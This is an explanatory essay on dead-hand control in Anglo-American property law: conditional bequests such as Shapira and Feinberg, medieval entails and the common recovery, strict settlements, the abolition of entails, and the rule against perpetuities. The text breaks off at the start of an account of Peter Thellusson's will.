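# Dead-hand control: how founders bind the future through entails, trusts and foundations, and what limits them

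## What dead-hand control is

Dead-hand control is the control a person keeps after death, through instructions such as a will, over property or the people who benefit from it. For example, a will that leaves a daughter a house only if she marries a man of a specified religion can influence her choices for years, whereas a will that leaves it to her outright has no further effect once she owns it. Lawyers have devised instruments that extend this control over many generations. Judges and legislators in England and the United States spent centuries restricting those instruments, but American states have recently restored much of the power.

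The Ohio case *Shapira v. Union National Bank* (1974) shows how dead-hand control works. David Shapira, an Ohio doctor, died in April 1973 and left most of his estate in equal shares to his three children. His son Daniel, an unmarried 21-year-old student, would receive his share only if he was married at his father's death to "a Jewish girl whose both parents were Jewish", or married such a woman within the next seven years. Until then the executor, the person who carries out a will, would hold the money. If Daniel married someone else, or did not marry within the seven years, his share would go to the State of Israel. A similar clause applied to his brother Mark. Daniel asked the court to give him his share free of the condition, and the judge refused.

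Daniel's lawyers first argued that a judge who enforced the marriage clause would be using state power to restrict his constitutional right to marry. They relied on *Shelley v. Kraemer* (1948), in which the US Supreme Court held that a state court may not enforce a private agreement to keep black families out of a neighbourhood, because the court's order is itself an act of the state. The judge replied that he was not being asked to stop Daniel from marrying anyone. The suit concerned an inheritance, to which Daniel had no constitutional right. Since an Ohio parent may disinherit a child entirely, a parent may also attach conditions to an inheritance.

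The remaining issue was public policy, the ground on which courts strike down conditions they find harmful. The judge accepted that a clause forbidding a first marriage altogether would be void, as would, generally, a clause that paid an heir to divorce. A partial restraint was valid if it left a reasonable choice. Daniel's lawyers cited an 1854 Virginia case, *Maddox v. Maddox*, in which a niece would lose her bequest unless she remained a Quaker. Her neighbourhood had only five or six unmarried Quaker men, and the Virginia court thought the condition close to a ban on marrying. The Ohio judge thought aeroplanes and telephones had made the comparison outdated, and he considered seven years ample time for reflection.

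The judge reasoned that because a father may disinherit his son, he may also attach terms to an inheritance. This argument is weaker than it looks. A father is equally free to disinherit a son for staying married, yet the judge agreed that a clause rewarding divorce would fail. The right to leave a son nothing therefore doesn't determine which conditions are acceptable, and courts must judge how much pressure on the living they will tolerate. Opinion on this has shifted. Lorenz (2011), in *Reaching from the Grave*, compares two Restatements, the American Law Institute's summaries of US law. The 1983 Restatement allowed clauses against marrying outside a faith if enough eligible partners remained, but the Restatement of trust law published in 2003 treats them as invalid.

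The Illinois Supreme Court upheld a restriction on whom heirs could marry in 2009. Max Feinberg, a Chicago dentist, died in 1986 and left a widow, Erla. He had directed that any grandchild who married a non-Jew who did not convert should count as dead for the purposes of his estate. The state's appellate court refused to enforce the clause in *In Re Estate of Feinberg* (2008), but the supreme court unanimously reversed that decision. Justice Rita Garman wrote that "Max and Erla were free to distribute their bounty as they saw fit", according to the Los Angeles Times article *Jewish disinheritance upheld by Illinois high court*. About $250,000 for each grandchild was at stake, and Lincoln Daily News (2009) noted that the ruling rested partly on technicalities of the estate.

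One of these concerned timing. A grandchild had to meet the condition before owning anything, which makes it a "condition precedent". A "condition subsequent" takes back a gift the heir already has, and courts are harder on this kind when it concerns marriage. Lorenz goes further and argues that a condition precedent of this sort raises no question of dead-hand control, only one of competing rights among the living. That seems too narrow, because any grandchild who knew of the clause had a reason to choose a spouse with Max Feinberg's wishes in mind, long after his death.

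### Freedom of disposition

Both courts started from freedom of disposition, an owner's legal power to decide who receives their property at death and on what conditions. Sitkoff (2018), in *Freedom of Disposition in American Succession Law*, calls it the organizing principle of American succession law and thinks no other modern legal system allows the dead so much control. American parents may leave their children nothing, but spouses have more protection. In all but one of the states that treat a couple's earnings as separate property, a surviving spouse can claim a fixed share, typically a third, regardless of the will. In states that treat those earnings as shared property, the survivor already owns half of them. Creditors and tax authorities also have claims, and the rule against perpetuities limits how long an owner can leave it uncertain who will take the property.

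In lectures reviewed by Bogert (1956) in *Public Policy and the Dead Hand*, the property scholar Lewis Simes defended the owner's freedom to disinherit children on the ground that American parents rarely do so without a reason. He would have made an exception for children who could not pay for their own maintenance and education, allowing them to claim what they needed. English law also starts from the owner's freedom, but since the Inheritance (Provision for Family and Dependants) Act 1975 a judge can override a will for the benefit of a child or other dependant.

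Many civil-law countries, whose private law rests on codes in the Roman tradition, give priority to the family's claim on an estate. The French code reserves a fixed part of a parent's estate for the children and lets the parent dispose freely only of the rest. This limits the conditions a parent can impose as well as the amount the parent can give away. Under French law, Daniel Shapira could have ignored his father's terms and kept his reserved share. The clause had force in Ohio because he would have inherited nothing if he ignored it.

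No legal system can give every owner full freedom to dispose of property. Alexander, in *The Dead Hand and the Law of Trusts in the Nineteenth Century*, calls this a paradox of liberal property law. Letting a donor restrict what the next owner does with a gift leaves the next owner with less freedom than the donor had, but letting the next owner ignore the restriction reduces the donor's freedom. Lam (2019), in *The Invisible Hand from the Grave*, observes that newly rich English landowners disliked inherited restrictions on land they wanted to buy, but found the same restrictions attractive for land they had bought.

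### Whose hand was dead

The term "dead hand" once referred to the recipient of land. "Mortmain", from the Old French for "dead hand", meant ownership of land by a church or other corporation that could never die. A medieval lord had a claim to military service from his tenants and drew much of his income from their deaths. He collected a payment when an heir took over, managed the land if the heir was a child, and took it back if there was no heir (escheat). When a tenant gave land to an abbey, the lord lost this income because the abbey never died and so never passed the land to an heir.

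Edward I prohibited such transfers in 1279, on pain of forfeiture. Under the text reproduced in Fordham's *Statute of Mortmain, 1279*, the immediate lord had a year to seize the land. If he did not, each higher lord in turn had six months to do so. If they all failed to act, the king took the land and granted it to someone who would help defend the realm. *Understanding the Measuring Life in the Rule Against Perpetuities*, a 1974 law-review note, quotes Simes's account of the term and the jurist Edward Coke's explanation that "a dead hand yieldeth no service".

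The "dead hand" came to mean the donor's hand much later. Lorenz traces the modern phrase to *The Dead Hand*, an 1880 book of addresses by the English barrister Arthur Hobhouse on endowments and family settlements. Hobhouse argued that the wishes of the dead should not stand in the way of the living. The Spectator's review that March found his case slightly overstated but welcomed it, since founders' wishes were in no danger of neglect. The old and new senses both apply to a charitable endowment, in which a perpetual institution holds property on terms set by a dead donor.

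### One house, several kinds of ownership

An example of one family can explain most of the vocabulary. Agnes owns a house outright, a form of ownership lawyers call a fee simple. She can live in the house, rent it out, sell it or leave it to anyone she likes. She has a son, Peter, and a granddaughter, Joan.

Suppose Agnes's will gives the house to Peter for his life and then to Joan. Peter can live there, but he cannot leave the house to a friend. Joan has a future interest, which means she already owns a right to the house but cannot move in until Peter dies. Her interest is also vested, because she is an identified person and only has to wait for Peter's interest to end. It would be contingent if the will gave her the house on the condition that she has qualified as a doctor by then. A gift to Peter's first great-grandchild, who does not yet exist, would also be contingent. In both cases,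 something besides Peter's death has to happen before anyone can name the next owner. An interest vests when that uncertainty ends, which can be long before the owner takes possession. Under the first will, Joan's right vests when Agnes dies, but she may wait forty years for the house.

Contingent interests make property hard to sell. As Sitkoff explains, a buyer can get clear title only if everyone with an interest in the property agrees to the sale, and an unborn great-grandchild cannot agree.

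A trust is a way round this. Agnes, now the settlor, transfers the house to a trustee, say a bank, to hold for Peter and Joan, the beneficiaries. The bank has legal title and deals with outsiders as the owner. Peter and Joan have equitable title, which lets them hold the bank to account for what it does with the property. If Agnes has given the bank a power of sale, it can sell the house to a stranger, who gets clear title, and invest the proceeds on the same terms. Peter then receives dividends instead of a place to live, and Agnes's instructions continue to apply, now to investments she never owned.

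### What each instrument lets a founder fix

Dr Shapira's clause could operate only once, within seven years. An entail, or fee tail, can last much longer but is narrower in scope. Agnes would give the house to Peter and his lineal descendants, and each holder would use it in turn. She would fix the beneficiaries by bloodline, but neither she nor the holders could adapt the arrangement to the people in it. Lam points out that a holder could not divide the estate among the children whom the line of succession passed over, or choose a better heir. The entail's only purpose is to keep land in the family, and in theory it lasts as long as the line does.

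A private trust can hold almost any kind of property, and it lets Agnes decide how much each descendant receives, who counts as a descendant, and what behaviour disqualifies an heir. Lam mentions trusts that pay only heirs who enter certain occupations, or that exclude those who smoke or convert to Catholicism. Agnes can also leave choices to the trustee, who will know things about Joan's children that she never could. The rule against perpetuities used to limit such trusts to roughly a century. In most American states, a settlor can now make them last for ever or for hundreds of years.

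If Agnes sets up a charitable foundation, either as a trust or a corporation, she chooses a purpose instead of individual beneficiaries. Her house might become a home for retired nurses. She can attach conditions about its name or use, and the foundation may last for ever if the law accepts its purpose as charitable. Courts and officials interpret "charitable" generously. Lam's examples include the care of abandoned guinea pigs, the preservation of Huey military aircraft and a professorship of parapsychology.

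### Who carries out the instructions

Only living people can enforce a dead person's conditions. Dr Shapira's clause needed an executor to keep the money from his son, a judge to uphold the refusal, and a rival claimant with something to gain. The judge gave great weight to the gift to Israel, which he took as proof of the father's conviction. The gift also removed an objection that had helped the Quaker niece in Virginia. The will in her case named nobody to take her bequest if she broke the condition, so the court treated the condition as a mere threat.

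The beneficiaries of a private trust do most of the enforcement. They can sue a trustee who departs from the terms, recover what the trust lost, and make the trustee surrender any profit. Sitkoff notes that the settlor traditionally could not sue, even while alive, although he thinks American trust law mainly serves the settlor's wishes. This works well for terms that at least one beneficiary wants to keep. If every beneficiary would be happier without a condition, its survival depends on a conscientious or cautious trustee, or on a court that refuses to release the beneficiaries from it.

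Charities have no such beneficiaries to sue, so enforcement falls largely to public officials, and Lam reports that state attorneys general keep staff to do it. Courts can be strict even when the living have agreed on something else. Joan Weill offered Paul Smith's College in New York a $20 million rescue and wanted her name added to the college's. The man who had left the land decades earlier had required that the name not change, and the courts held the college to his condition.

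The people who enforce dead-hand control have their own interests. The legal scholar Ray Madoff attributes its growth in America less to the wishes of the dead than to the trustees, bankers and financial firms who earn a living from it. The Hudson Institute summarised this argument in *Dawn of the Dead* (2010).

Courts can also make a founder's terms unenforceable. A testator in Macon, Georgia, left land in trust to the city as a park for white people only. When the city could no longer lawfully run a segregated park, its officials resigned as trustees and private citizens took their place. The US Supreme Court ruled in *Evans v. Newton* (1966) that the new trustees were still performing a public function and that the Constitution bound them as it had bound the city. The terms of the will were unchanged, but no trustee could lawfully turn a black visitor away.

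## Entails and family settlements, and how heirs escaped them

A thirteenth-century English landowner who wanted to provide for a married daughter could give land to her, her husband and the heirs of their bodies, meaning their children and later descendants. If the line died out, the land would return to the giver or his heir. The king's judges treated the birth of a child as a condition of the gift, so once the couple had a child they could sell the land. The child might then inherit nothing, and the giver lost any prospect of getting the land back.

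Parliament stopped this in 1285. The opening chapter of *The Statute of Westminster the Second (De Donis Conditionalibus) 1285*, whose Latin name means "on conditional gifts", records the givers' complaint that it was "very hard" to see their written wishes ignored. Courts now had to follow "the Will of the Giver" as the deed expressed it. The couple could no longer sell the land away from their descendants, and if they had no descendants, it went back to the giver's family. The statute also voided any later "fine" on such land, which was a transfer made by settling a sham lawsuit. Land given before 1285 stayed under the old law.

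The holder of an entail could live on the land, farm it and collect the rents. He could also transfer it, but only for his own lifetime. Cronan explains in *And the Heirs of His Trust Corpus* that when the holder died, his heir could sue the buyer and take the land back. A lender who had accepted the land as security could likewise lose it when the borrower died. Few people would pay full price or lend much on those terms, and the holder had little reason to spend money on improvements.

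The statute was vague about how long its restrictions would last. It restrained the people "to whom the Land was given", but it is unclear whether it also restrained their children. According to the Ames Foundation's *Statutes De Donis and Quia Emptores*, the historian T. F. T. Plucknett thought someone had hastily amended this passage. In 1312 William Bereford, chief justice of the Court of Common Pleas, held that the drafter had meant to bind descendants down to the fourth degree and had carelessly left the words out. Later judges dropped that limit. By the fifteenth century entails covered much of the land in England.

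### The common recovery

Holders of entailed land could destroy the entail by losing a lawsuit on purpose, in a procedure called a "common recovery". It relied on the guarantee of title that a medieval seller of land usually gave the buyer. If a stranger sued for the land, the buyer could call the seller into court to defend the title, which lawyers called vouching to warranty. A seller who failed owed the buyer other land of equal value. The University of Nottingham's *Common Recovery* prints the record of an 1817 recovery in which Sir Thomas Woollaston White freed an estate of twenty houses and more than a thousand acres in Nottinghamshire.

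1. White, who held the land in tail, transferred it to an associate, James Hall. The deed set out the purpose of the whole exercise.
2. Thomas Ward Denison sued Hall. He claimed that the land was his and that a man named Hugh Hunt had wrongfully put him out of it within the previous thirty years. Hunt was a stock fiction who appears in most recoveries.
3. Hall replied that he had the land from White, and called on White to defend the title.
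4. White accepted through his attorney, and in turn called on George Humphrys, who was present in court, as the guarantor of his own title. Humphrys was the "common vouchee", a part that the court crier often played.
5. Humphrys denied the story about Hunt and agreed to a trial. Denison asked leave to speak to him in private, and the two of them went out. Only Denison came back.
6. The court held Humphrys in contempt and gave judgment against him by default. Denison won the land from Hall. Hall won land of equal value from White, and White won land of equal value from Humphrys, who had none.

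The judgment against Humphrys was worthless, but it made the scheme respectable. White's descendants, and anyone who stood to take the estate if his line failed, had lost it but had a claim on paper to whatever land Humphrys handed over in its place, so the law could treat them as compensated. Denison, who had been part of the plan from the start, won on the strength of a title supposedly older than the entail, so he took the land free of it. The land went to two trustees for sale, and the Duke of Newcastle eventually bought it. A holder who wanted to keep his estate would use a friendly claimant who conveyed it straight back to him in fee simple.

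Lawyers date the acceptance of this procedure from Taltarum's Case in 1472, the first reported case to discuss it, but the practice is probably somewhat older. The Ames Foundation's *Estates and Future Interests 16th and 17th Century Style*, the outline of a Harvard legal history lecture, describes the entail as holding firm only until the middle of the fifteenth century.

Landowners then tried to draft entails that no holder could break. One method was a forfeiture clause, under which any holder who began a recovery would at once lose the land to the next in line. The judges upheld such a clause in Scholastica's Case in the early 1570s but rejected another in Mary Portington's Case in 1614. A second method was to entail a long lease, for example of two hundred years, instead of the land itself, because a recovery required a freeholder and a leaseholder was not one. The courts held that the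 first person to receive such a lease took the whole of it and could sell it. Siegel (1982) collects these decisions in *John Chipman Gray, Legal Formalism, and the Transformation of Perpetuities Law*, along with Mildmay's Case, in which the judges called the power to suffer a recovery an "inseparable incident" of the entail, meaning that an owner could not create an entail without it.

### The strict settlement

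A recovery needed an adult who held the entail. In the seventeenth century lawyers devised the strict settlement, under which there was usually no such adult.

Suppose William holds the family estate for his life, and his eldest son Thomas, who has just turned 21, is due to take it in tail when William dies. Together they can bar the entail, because William is in possession and Thomas holds the interest that a recovery needs. When they do, their solicitor briefly becomes the outright owner, then conveys the land back on new terms. William has it for life, then Thomas for life, and then it goes in tail to Thomas's eldest son, who is not yet born. The deed also provides an income for William's widow and lump sums, known as portions, for the younger children.

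Thomas would have held an entail and could have sold everything after a single lawsuit. He has given that up and is now only a life tenant. His son, Edward, will hold the entail but cannot make a binding transfer until he is 21. Until then, only a special Act of Parliament can break the settlement.

The scheme was vulnerable because an unborn child's interest was contingent, and the common law destroyed a contingent interest if the life interest before it ended too soon. Thomas could have wiped out his son's rights by ending his own life interest before Edward was born. Drafters therefore added trustees, whose interest would fill the gap if Thomas tried this and keep his son's interest alive. The Ames Foundation outline records such trustees as early as 1600, though Chancery, the court that enforced trusts, did not firmly uphold the device until 1732.

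When Edward comes of age, the family has to make a new settlement. He and Thomas can now bar the entail together, and if they do nothing, Edward can bar it alone once his father dies. A settlement could tie up the land only for the lives of the present generation and the childhood of the next. Families who kept an estate intact for two centuries did so by getting each heir to sign a new settlement.

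Fathers usually used money to get the son's signature. At 21 Edward stands to inherit the estate but has no income, since everything it earns belongs to his father. He can refuse to sign and wait to inherit, but that may take thirty years. In the Ames Foundation outline's version of the scene, the young man asks for funds to make an impression in London society, and his father agrees on condition that they visit the family solicitor first. Gilmour, in *Excepting the Aristocratical*, a review of John Habakkuk's history of English landownership, adds that a father could threaten to leave his son penniless until he himself died. Most fathers didn't need to, because sons generally shared the family's ambitions. Habakkuk found only one who refused on principle, the poet Shelley, who thought the money could do more good elsewhere and accepted a heavy loss.

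Marriage also created pressure for a resettlement. A bride's parents often contributed property, and before the wedding they wanted an income secured for her widowhood and her children placed first in the line of succession. Younger relatives also had reason to want a resettlement when the heir came of age. Bogart and Richardson (2009) write in *Making property productive* that these relatives could lose their claim to support if the estate passed to an heir whom the old settlement did not bind.

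It is uncertain how reliably this worked. Many eighteenth-century fathers died before their eldest sons were 21, and such a son could bar the entail at 21 without anyone being able to stop him. The Ames Foundation outline suggests that mothers and family expectations may often have persuaded him to resettle anyway, but notes that historians have not done the research. Habakkuk's single example of an heir who refused on principle does not resolve the question either, since a son who waited for his inheritance and then sold some land would not count as a refuser.

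### How much land, and at what cost

Bogart and Richardson report estimates that between a quarter and three-quarters of English land was under strict settlement when the practice was at its peak. The deeds were private, so a closer figure is hard to reach. Large landowners held most of their land this way, and some yeoman families put a single farm under settlement.

The life tenant of a settled estate could not sell or mortgage it, or grant a lease that would outlast him, unless the deed allowed it. If he felled timber, opened a mine or turned ploughland into pasture, his successor might sue him for the damage even if the change had made the estate more valuable. Early deeds seldom gave wider powers, partly because nobody knew how Chancery would interpret a new clause and partly because the settlor could not know who would inherit. If the line of eldest sons ended, the land might pass to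 a cousin whom the settlor had never trusted, and the settlor's widow might then depend on him. A cousin who was already alive when the family made the settlement was also bound by it, so the restrictions could last until he had a son and the son grew up.

Families who could not wait petitioned Parliament. Between 1660 and 1830 it passed about 3,500 "estate Acts", most of which let a named family sell, lease or improve land that a settlement had tied up. Parliament checked that each proposal protected everyone with an interest in the land, including heirs not yet born. Bogart and Richardson find that these Acts were concentrated around London and in industrial districts such as Lancashire, where land had become far more valuable in new uses than in old ones. The pattern suggests that settlements were holding back real opportunities, and it shows that the people who made them had often misjudged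 what their land would be good for, though a correlation cannot show how much growth the Acts produced.

The system had defenders, including Samuel Johnson, whom Gilmour quotes as saying that an entail expressed "the preference of a family to an individual". Johnson valued established families that a district could look to for leadership. But he also wanted some land left on the market, because people would have less reason to make money if they could not use it to found a family of their own.

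### Did the judges have a policy?

Legal historians disagree about what the judges were trying to do. Siegel argues that they were pursuing a policy against dynastic control. On this account, lawyers before the late nineteenth century saw the rules on entails and future interests as separate answers to a single problem, that landowners kept trying to fix the ownership of their wealth indefinitely. Judges in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries objected that this obstructed trade, made sons unruly by guaranteeing their inheritance, and kept a traitor's land in his family when the Crown wanted to confiscate it. The decisions against forfeiture clauses and entailed leases fit this reading well, because in each one the court blocked a new way of fixing ownership indefinitely.

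Alternatively, the judges may have been mostly working out the consequences of technical concepts, such as warranty and freehold possession, with land becoming easier to sell as a by-product. Siegel replies that drafters rarely used contingent interests before the mid-sixteenth century, so medieval ideas may have influenced the rules about them but did not dictate them. This is a good reply for contingent interests but a weaker one for the common recovery, which rested entirely on the old law of warranty and was in use a century before the Elizabethan judges explained their reasoning.

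The law may also not have been moving in a steady direction. Bonfield (2011), in *Patterns of marriage settlement 1601–1659*, notes that little more than a generation separated Scholastica's Case from Mary Portington's Case, and thinks the judges' commitment to free sale could have been reversed. In *The emergence of the strict settlement*, he traces the form used before the strict settlement, a life interest followed by an entail, partly to a change in the common-law judges' attitude to contingent interests. The courts therefore helped make possible the arrangement that replaced the unbreakable entail. According to the Ames Foundation outline, even the Duke of Norfolk's Case (1682), famous for its denunciation of perpetuities, was a decision in their favour.

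The policy account seems right about the common-law judges who dealt with forfeiture clauses around 1600, but it is much less convincing for the whole period. Bereford's ruling in 1312 made entails last longer, and Chancery made settlements safer by protecting the interests of unborn sons. Chancery judges also cared more about the security of beneficiaries than the convenience of buyers. From 1472 onwards, the courts held fairly steadily to a more modest principle, which Cronan also draws from the common recovery. A family could keep its land for a very long time, but no single grant could keep it there for ever, and eventually a living person had to be able to dispose of it.

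### Abolition

Legislatures went further than the judges had. Virginia abolished entails in October 1776, three months after the Declaration of Independence, and made every holder of entailed property its outright owner. The Act covered enslaved people as well as land, because Virginia law had allowed owners to entail both. Thomas Jefferson, who drafted the bill, argued that entails cheated creditors, discouraged improvement and, as the Elizabethan judges had also complained, made children disobedient.

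Many other American states followed, partly out of hostility to aristocracy, and several wrote a ban on "perpetuities" into their constitutions. Horowitz and Sitkoff, in *Unconstitutional Perpetual Trusts*, conclude that these bans were aimed at entails, and they regard today's perpetual trust as effectively an entail. Entails remain possible in Maine, Massachusetts and Rhode Island but have almost no practical effect. In Maine and Massachusetts, the holder can end one with an ordinary deed of sale.

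Spain's reform was slower and less secure. Spanish noble families held their estates under the *mayorazgo*, an entail that the Laws of Toro had regulated since 1505. Holders had no equivalent of the common recovery and generally needed a royal licence to sell. The Spanish parliament abolished the *mayorazgo* in 1820, Ferdinand VII restored it after he regained absolute power in 1823, and a liberal government abolished it again in 1836. Under the 1820 law, the present holder could dispose of half the estate at once, and the other half went at his death to the next heir, who would own it free of the entail.

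England reformed entails in stages, at first changing only the procedure for barring them. The Fines and Recoveries Act 1833 replaced the sham lawsuit with a simple deed. A son whose father was in possession under a settlement still needed the father's consent to bar the entail completely, and families kept resettling their estates as before.

The Settled Land Act 1882 made a larger change by allowing the life tenant to sell the land without the trustees' consent, whatever the settlor had written. Gilmour says that this effectively abolished the strict settlement, while according to the Ames Foundation outline, settlements remained popular until heavy taxation after the Second World War. Both can be right, because the land could now be sold but the proceeds went to the trustees on the terms of the settlement. A settlement of farms could therefore become a settlement of railway shares, with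 the wealth still tied up until taxation reached it. Sir William Harcourt, the chancellor who brought in death duties on land in 1894, was a younger son and was openly pleased that the duties would fall on eldest sons.

People could still create new entails in England until the Trusts of Land and Appointment of Trustees Act 1996 took effect in January 1997, although historians often date their abolition to 1925, as Cronan does. The Law of Property Act 1925 ended the entail as a form of legal ownership of land, but the section Cronan cites preserved it as an equitable interest under a trust. Hardly anyone had wanted to create one for decades, because an ordinary family trust was more flexible and no heir could end it by staging a lawsuit.

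## The rule against perpetuities and the limit on accumulating income

An heir could free entailed land with a common recovery, but some other gifts could withstand one. In *Pells v. Brown* (1620), a will had given land to one man outright, on the terms that a second man would have it if the first died childless while the second was alive. The first man went through a recovery, but the judges held, as the Ames Foundation outline records, that the second man's right survived it. Lawyers call a right like this, which takes property from its owner when some event happens, an executory interest. No living holder of the land could get rid of one, so a landowner free to name any event could have controlled an estate for centuries. The courts had to limit how distant the event could be, and that limit became the rule against perpetuities.

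### The Duke of Norfolk's Case

In 1647 Henry Frederick Howard, Earl of Arundel, was planning his succession. His eldest son, Thomas, was mentally incapable, and the family did not intend to let him marry unless he recovered. The earldom would pass to Thomas and then, almost certainly, to the second son, Henry. The earl wanted Henry to live on the profits of the barony of Greystoke until he inherited the earldom. Henry would then no longer need Greystoke, so it would go to a younger brother, Charles, and then to the brothers below him if Charles's male line died out.

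The earl's lawyer, Orlando Bridgeman, gave trustees a 200-year lease of the barony and wrote the plan into the terms of the trust. The trustees were to pay the profits to Henry and his male heirs. If Thomas died without a son during Henry's lifetime, so that Henry became earl, they were to pay Charles and his male heirs instead.

Thomas died childless in 1677, and Henry, now Duke of Norfolk, kept Greystoke. He had used a common recovery to bar the entail on the land, and a compliant trustee had transferred the lease to him. Charles sued. Lord Chancellor Nottingham heard the case in 1682 with the chief judges of the three common-law courts, and a printer published his reasons three years later as *The Arguments of the Right Honourable, the late Lord Chancellor Nottingham*.

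All four men agreed that if Charles's right was good, Henry had taken the lease in breach of trust and must compensate him. They also agreed that the gifts to the brothers after Charles were void, because they depended on Charles's male line ending, which might be many generations away. The three chief judges thought Charles's own gift failed too. They applied the old rule on entailed leases, which gave the whole lease to Henry as its first recipient. Some sixty years earlier, in *Child v. Baylie*, the judges had struck down a very similar gift.

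Nottingham disagreed with all three. He defined a perpetuity as a settlement with future rights that the present holder had no power to bar. Such settlements "fight against God", he said, because their makers claim a stability that human affairs do not have. Charles's right was different because it could not stay uncertain for long. By the time Henry died, everyone would know whether Thomas had died before him without a son. The chief justice of the King's Bench had conceded that the earl could have reached the same result by ending Henry's lease and having a new one arise for Charles. Nottingham replied that such a distinction would be "laughed at all over the Christian World". He also feared upsetting the many marriage settlements that used similar terms.

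He reasoned that a gift's validity should depend on how soon its uncertainty must end, rather than on its form. He set no maximum period, which gave people drafting wills little guidance. He imagined an opponent asking about a gift that might take effect in twenty-one years, in a hundred, or at any time while Westminster Hall stood, and answered that he would stop "wherever any visible inconvenience doth appear".

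Nottingham died within months. Francis North, one of the three chief judges who had disagreed with him, took over the court and reversed the decision in 1683, and Charles appealed to the House of Lords. *The Case of the Duke of Norfolk*, a pamphlet opposing the appeal, argued that ten of the twelve judges had supported *Child v. Baylie*. It also argued that a victory for Charles would harm Henry's son, because Henry had sold land he owed the son under a marriage agreement and had given him Greystoke to make up for it. The Lords found for Charles in June 1685.

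The courts took about 150 years to settle the length of the period. One question was how many lives a settlor could use to measure it. *Understanding the Measuring Life in the Rule Against Perpetuities* traces the answer to a judge's remark in 1670 that a series of gifts was valid if "all the candles be light at once", meaning all the people concerned were already alive. A court explained in 1734 that using twenty lives was no worse than using one, because only the last survivor's life mattered. Judges also allowed extra time for a child of the next generation to grow up, which became a flat 21 years. In 1833 the House of Lords upheld a gift that depended on twenty-eight lives.

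### Gray's sentence

John Chipman Gray, a Harvard law professor, gave the classic statement of the fully developed rule in his treatise. "No interest is good unless it must vest, if at all," he wrote, within twenty-one years after "some life in being at the creation of the ...". Schanzenbach and Sitkoff (2006) quote this statement as their starting point in *Perpetuities or Taxes?*.

- "No interest" refers to future interests that are still contingent. The rule ignores a vested right such as Joan's right to the house.
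- "Must vest" demands certainty from the start. The court asks whether the gift could possibly vest too late, and a single far-fetched possibility makes it void.
- "If at all" allows for gifts that come to nothing. Charles Howard would never have received Greystoke if Thomas had left a son who outlived Henry. The rule requires only that the gift either vest or fail in time.
- "Some life in being" means the life of anyone alive or in the womb at the start. This person need not receive anything. Whoever defends the gift has to find one such person and prove that the uncertainty will end within 21 years of that person's death.
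- "At the creation of the interest" fixes the starting date. For a will this is the day the testator dies, and for an ordinary deed it is the day of delivery.

Suppose Agnes dies in 2000 and leaves £100,000 to "Peter's first child to reach 25". Peter is alive and has one child, Joan, who is three. Joan will probably receive the money in 2022, when she turns 25, but a court applying the rule must also consider the following sequence of events.

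| Year | What might happen |
|---|---|
| 2000 | Agnes dies. |
| 2001 | Peter has a second child, Sam. |
| 2002 | Peter, Joan and everyone else who was alive when Agnes died are dead. |
| 2022 | Sam turns 21. |
| 2023 | The perpetuity period ends. |
| 2026 | Sam turns 25. |

Sam was born after Agnes died, so his life cannot be used to measure the perpetuity period. On these facts he would qualify three years too late. The gift is therefore void from the day of Agnes's death, and Joan loses it even though nobody expects the disaster to happen.

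If Agnes had written 21 instead of 25, the gift would have been valid. Peter cannot have children after his death, apart from a child already in the womb, whom the law allows for, so every child of his must reach 21, if at all, within 21 years of his death. The official notes to the *Perpetuities and Accumulations Act 2009* use the same reasoning for a gift at 21. That reasoning fails for a gift at 25 if Peter leaves a child under four, as Dukeminier and Krier point out in *The Rise of the Perpetual Trust*. The gift at 25 would have been valid if Peter had died before Agnes, because all his children would then have been alive or in the womb when the will took effect, and each would reach 25 within their own lifetime or not at all.

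### Fertile octogenarians and royal babies

The demand for certainty produced some notorious results. A testator leaves a fund to pay income to an elderly woman for life, then to her children for their lives, and then to divide the capital among her grandchildren who are still living. The law presumed that a person of any age could have another child. Such a child might outlive everyone now alive by more than 21 years, so the gift to the grandchildren was void. W. Barton Leach, a later Harvard professor, made this the case of the "fertile octogenarian". (The woman could just as well be 70, the age in Dukeminier and Krier's version.)

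Leach also named the "unborn widow" case, in which a fund pays a man for life, then his widow for life, and then goes to whichever of his descendants are living. He is married, but his wife might die and he might marry someone who was not yet born when the testator died. She could survive him by decades, so the gift to the descendants fails. Other gifts failed because they depended on a gravel pit running out or an executor finishing his work, which might never happen.

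A careful drafter could avoid all this and use the same rule to make a trust last a very long time. Since the measuring lives need not belong to beneficiaries, a trust could run until 21 years after the death of the last descendant of Queen Victoria who was alive when it began. Drafters could use the royal family because it is large and its births and deaths are public. If the youngest of those descendants was a baby who lived to 90, the trust could continue for 111 years. Dukeminier and Krier note that an American lawyer could do much the same by using a dozen healthy babies as the measuring lives.

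The one practical limit on the choice was that people had to be able to find out when the last chosen person had died, so a settlor could not name everyone in a large country.

### Why stop there?

Lawyers usually give the rule two purposes. It keeps property marketable, because everyone with a claim on it will periodically be known and can agree to sell, and it limits control by the dead. The rule never directly required a trust to end after a certain time, but it had nearly that effect. Once the period was over and the beneficiaries were all known, they could end the trust and share out the property, and the settlor could not prevent it.

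Arthur Hobhouse, the barrister who wrote *The Dead Hand*, made the best argument for measuring the period by lives. He thought there was a natural line between the people and events a settlor could see and those he could not. For people the settlor knew, Hobhouse argued, his affection and judgement would probably produce better arrangements than any general law. But the settlor could feel no affection for people beyond that line, and there "the wisest judgment is constantly baffled by the course of events".

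The earl's settlement shows why this is attractive. He knew Thomas's condition and had good reason to want Charles to have Greystoke once Henry had the title, but he could not know who would need an estate when Charles's male line died out. Dukeminier and Krier likewise explain the period as a compromise that let a father protect land from an incompetent son he had watched grow up. The extra 21 years covered children who were too young for anyone to judge.

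The rule followed Hobhouse's line only roughly. Sitkoff and Schanzenbach (2005), in *Jurisdictional Competition for Trust Funds*, observe that a settlor with a living grandchild can validly provide for that grandchild's unborn children. The first descendants the settlor cannot provide for are great-great-grandchildren. The royal lives clause departs from the line altogether, because it ties the length of a settlor's power over his family to the lifespans of people he has probably never met.

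Jonathan Macey, a law professor whom Schanzenbach and Sitkoff cite, makes the more basic objection that a settlor knows the future is uncertain and will allow for that when writing the trust. This is a fair point about trusts that give the trustee wide discretion, but it is less convincing for fixed instructions, such as an order to keep a particular farm, because they make no allowance for uncertainty.

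### Thellusson's millions

Peter Thellusson's will complied with the rule against perpetuities but still alarmed Parliament. The son of a Genevan banker, he came to England in 1760 with a legacy of £12,000 and grew rich from finance, shipping and West Indian sugar. The Scottish Law Commission's *Discussion Paper on Accumulation of Income and Lifetime of Private Trusts* (2010) puts his fortune at about £800,000 when he died in 1797. He left his widow more than £2,000 a year, each daughter £12,000, and each son £7,600 on top of large earlier gifts. In his will he urged his sons to avoid "ostentation, vanity and pompous shew".

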